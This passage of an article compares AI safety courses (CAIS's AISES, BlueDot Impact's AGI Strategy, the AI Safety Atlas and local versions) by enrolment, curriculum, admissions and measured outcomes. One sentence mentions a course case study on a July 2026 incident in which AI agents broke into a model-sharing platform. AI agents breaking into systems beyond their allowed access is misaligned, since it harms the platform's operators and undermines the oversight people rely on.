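| Support afterwards | Help with identifying next steps | Alumni network, advice, and grants of up to $200,000 |

The participant numbers are the hardest to compare. CAIS ran only one cohort in 2024, while BlueDot's figure covers several courses, including biosecurity. BlueDot also doesn't define "trained", the word it uses for its totals. It probably counts everyone who took a course, whether or not they finished, because it gives the same figure of over 10,000 for people trained and for people who have taken its courses.

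BlueDot's totals don't always agree. In December 2026 the AGI Strategy page gave both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. *About us* lists 400 participants for the first course in 2022 and 900 people for 2023, yet by about the start of 2024 BlueDot was reporting more than 2,000 graduates. The 400 may leave out other courses that year. Whether the current total is 10,000 or 12,000, BlueDot has reached roughly ten times as many people as CAIS.

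### One textbook or many authors?

AISES participants read a single book by Hendrycks, which introduces its terms in order and uses them consistently. AGI Strategy participants read pieces by many people writing for different audiences, so they have to connect more of the ideas themselves.

BlueDot can update its course quickly because it assigns separate readings, which it can replace individually. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, the page for a local version in late 2026, lists 27 of the core readings. Twenty of them date from 2025 or 2026, after Hendrycks posted the latest preprint of the textbook. The first unit includes a case study on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

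Separate readings also make it easier to include disagreement. The fourth unit in BlueDot Impact's outline has a section on objections, in which participants read "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal for getting through the transition to AGI, along with critiques by Tom Davidson and Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum for BlueDot's 2022 alignment course.

But readings by many authors can still cover a narrow range of views. Eli Lifland wrote or co-wrote three of the 27 readings, and Holden Karnofsky wrote two. Judging by the titles, none of the readings argues that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, so a sceptical participant might have to bring those arguments to the discussion.

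### One general course or several specialised ones?

Everyone who takes AISES follows the same broad syllabus. BlueDot's AGI Strategy course and one of its specialised courses together take 50 to 65 hours, about as long as AISES, but participants spend about half or more of that time on a single area. The BlueDot combination is probably a better use of time for someone who already knows they want to do technical research or work on policy.

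The clearest difference is in ethics. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, Ang (2026) tells applicants that the course isn't an AI ethics course and doesn't cover fairness metrics or biased hiring tools. The textbook covers fairness, wellbeing and moral uncertainty, none of which appears in the AGI Strategy outline. The outline also omits safety engineering and complex systems.

AGI Strategy gives more space to careers than AISES does. The last of its five units is about choosing a focus and making a plan, and participants can write a one-page summary of what they want to do next. AISES participants produce a project they can show an employer, but they may still not know which job to apply for.

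BlueDot Impact has moved longer projects into a separate course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. It has described the sprint as a 30-hour course for people who can already code, with weekly mentoring from an expert. The sprint wasn't among the four courses on BlueDot's home page in November 2026, so BlueDot may no longer run it regularly.

### Whom BlueDot admits

AGI Strategy has become hard to get into. In 2022 BlueDot offered places on its alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants (76%). By April 2026, according to Ang, it was rejecting more than half of applications to AGI Strategy.

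Ang says a good CV isn't enough. BlueDot has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted others with more modest titles who were already making progress. It looks for people who are applying for roles, going to events, building things or talking to people in the field. Ang also suggests that applicants consider whether they will act on the course within six months.

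This makes sense for an organisation that wants more people working on AI safety. It also means many participants were already moving into the field before the course began.

### What BlueDot measures

BlueDot's most detailed public results are for its alignment courses. Jones compares the June 2024 run with earlier ones:

| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
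| Submitted projects rated high-quality | – | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |
| Participants who attended session 8 | – | 71% | 67% |

Jones has a plausible explanation for the large rise in projects. BlueDot kept people in the same groups for the project phase, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, and checked their progress more often. The rise in quality is less certain because BlueDot also changed how it judged projects. In June it formally hired judges for the first time, and they may have been more generous than the staff and facilitators who had judged before.

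Jones thinks attendance may have dipped because BlueDot had added an extra week. If so, length probably affects attendance at AISES too.

Jones reports that some participants found the week on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) too difficult, and that BlueDot had to break up groups that had become too small. Jones rates the course "okay, but not excellent" at building both motivation and skills. Several participants and a facilitator thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial project. The same complaint could apply to the AISES project.

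Even these figures are weak evidence of what participants went on to do. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* counted someone as "highly engaged" if they missed at most one session, but admitted that this was a poor guide to later impact. Staff knew of several very effective participants whom their measures had missed.

Newer results of this kind are hard to find. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists blog posts from the first months of the year, and none of the titles looks like a review of a recent cohort. BlueDot Impact's posts from July to September include one on Context Week, a four-day experiment in teaching people about AI safety, but apparently no review of AGI Strategy. CAIS has published nothing comparable even to the 2024 results.

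### Do BlueDot's participants change career?

The best evidence comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which followed up on the 342 people who received offers. Staff read participants' course applications, looked the participants up online and sent them a survey in January 2024. They estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety at the start and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by the follow-up.

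That is an increase of 105 people, but BlueDot doesn't credit the course with all of them. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost £150,000 in total (about £440 per student), or about £7,500 for each of those 20.

This is much better evidence than a list of successful graduates. Still, BlueDot had no comparison group, and interest in AI grew a lot between 2022 and 2024. Some of the 20 might have become interested even without the course, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. However, the course could have been decisive for some of the 85, who had plans but might never have carried them out without it.

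BlueDot now makes a bolder claim on its home page, that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't explain how it calculated this figure or what makes a role impactful. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, which is hard to reconcile with the statement on the same page that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. On the Technical AI Safety page, BlueDot says that hundreds of its alumni do such work. The 25% may cover only people who finished recent courses, or include jobs outside AI safety.

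### How local groups choose

Local organisers can use either provider's material without sending anyone to its official course. BlueDot makes this particularly easy. BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)* lets groups copy and adapt its reading lists, exercises and discussion plans without asking, provided they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as an official one. Groups can also use BlueDot's facilitator training materials and apply for money for a venue or snacks. Around the start of 2024, BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula. CAIS has published no comparable estimate.

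AISIG, the Groningen group that switched to AISES for its broader scope, still thought that students with technical and legal backgrounds needed different courses, so it planned separate technical and governance cohorts. The technical cohort would have extra sessions on subjects such as interpretability and adversarial attacks, and the governance cohort would spend more time on real cases.

By contrast, a group at Northwestern University drew most of the material for its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* from AI Safety Fundamentals and concentrated on catastrophic risks, which it considered neglected relative to their scale. The fellowship had only about an hour of reading a week for six weeks, so a 494-page textbook would have been difficult to fit in.

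AI Safety Montréal chose BlueDot's AGI Strategy for a course that runs from 23 November to 21 December 2026. Its 10 to 12 participants meet in person for three hours every Monday, in English or French depending on the group's needs. They use BlueDot's latest readings in a format BlueDot doesn't offer.

Other groups write their own curriculum. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, for example, was an eight-week reading group in spring 2026 with no work between meetings. Organisers disagree about whether local introductory courses are worth the effort when BlueDot already exists. In *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that local courses are worthwhile because a well-advertised general course will attract at least a few exceptionally able people.

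### The AI Safety Atlas

The AI Safety Atlas, from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), is another free textbook that organisers can use. It is open-source and has nine chapters online, with video lectures and guides for facilitators. In CeSIA's *Impact*, Josh Thorsteinson, who organised a course at the University of British Columbia, calls it the "most up-to-date resource I know" for a systematic introduction.

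CeSIA reports more than 1,000 students, as CAIS does for AISES, but also explains where many of them come from. About 100 a year are at two French universities, ENS Paris and ENS Paris-Saclay, and another 250 attend bootcamps by ML4Good, which runs short intensive courses in several countries. CeSIA's figure of 7,300 independent readers a year is a projection, so it shouldn't be added to the student count.

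For summer 2025, AI Safety Collab (2025), a network that helps local groups run courses together, offered a technical track based on the Atlas and a governance track based on BlueDot's material, but none based on AISES. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists one Collab cohort with 236 participants from more than 30 countries, almost as many as the first AISES cohort. AI Safety Collab (2025) reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds had finished. When it advertised a shorter course for early 2026, it reported 54% completion in recent cohorts and average satisfaction of 9.5 out of 10. The satisfaction score may be too high if people who dropped out didn't answer the survey.

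### Why there is no clear winner

BlueDot's main advantage in this comparison is that it has published results, while CAIS has not published comparable ones. This doesn't mean that BlueDot teaches better, and even complete figures would be misleading because the courses differ in admissions.

The share of a course's graduates who work in AI safety depends partly on whom the course admits. Suppose two courses each lead an extra five people in every hundred to work in the field. The first admits people who are already applying for jobs in AI safety, 30% of whom would have found one anyway. The second admits a wider range of people, only 5% of whom would have. A year later, 35% of the first group and 10% of the second work in AI safety, so the first course looks more than three times as effective even though both had the same effect.

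Completion rates are also hard to compare. Someone can finish the intensive version of AGI Strategy in five days, while an AISES participant has to continue for three months and produce a project, which leaves more time for work or illness to interrupt. A lower completion rate for AISES would therefore not be surprising, even if its teaching were better.

Testing participants' knowledge before and after each course would be more informative, as long as the test covered only topics that both courses teach. BlueDot's 2024 alignment course had comprehension exercises, but participants marked their own answers.
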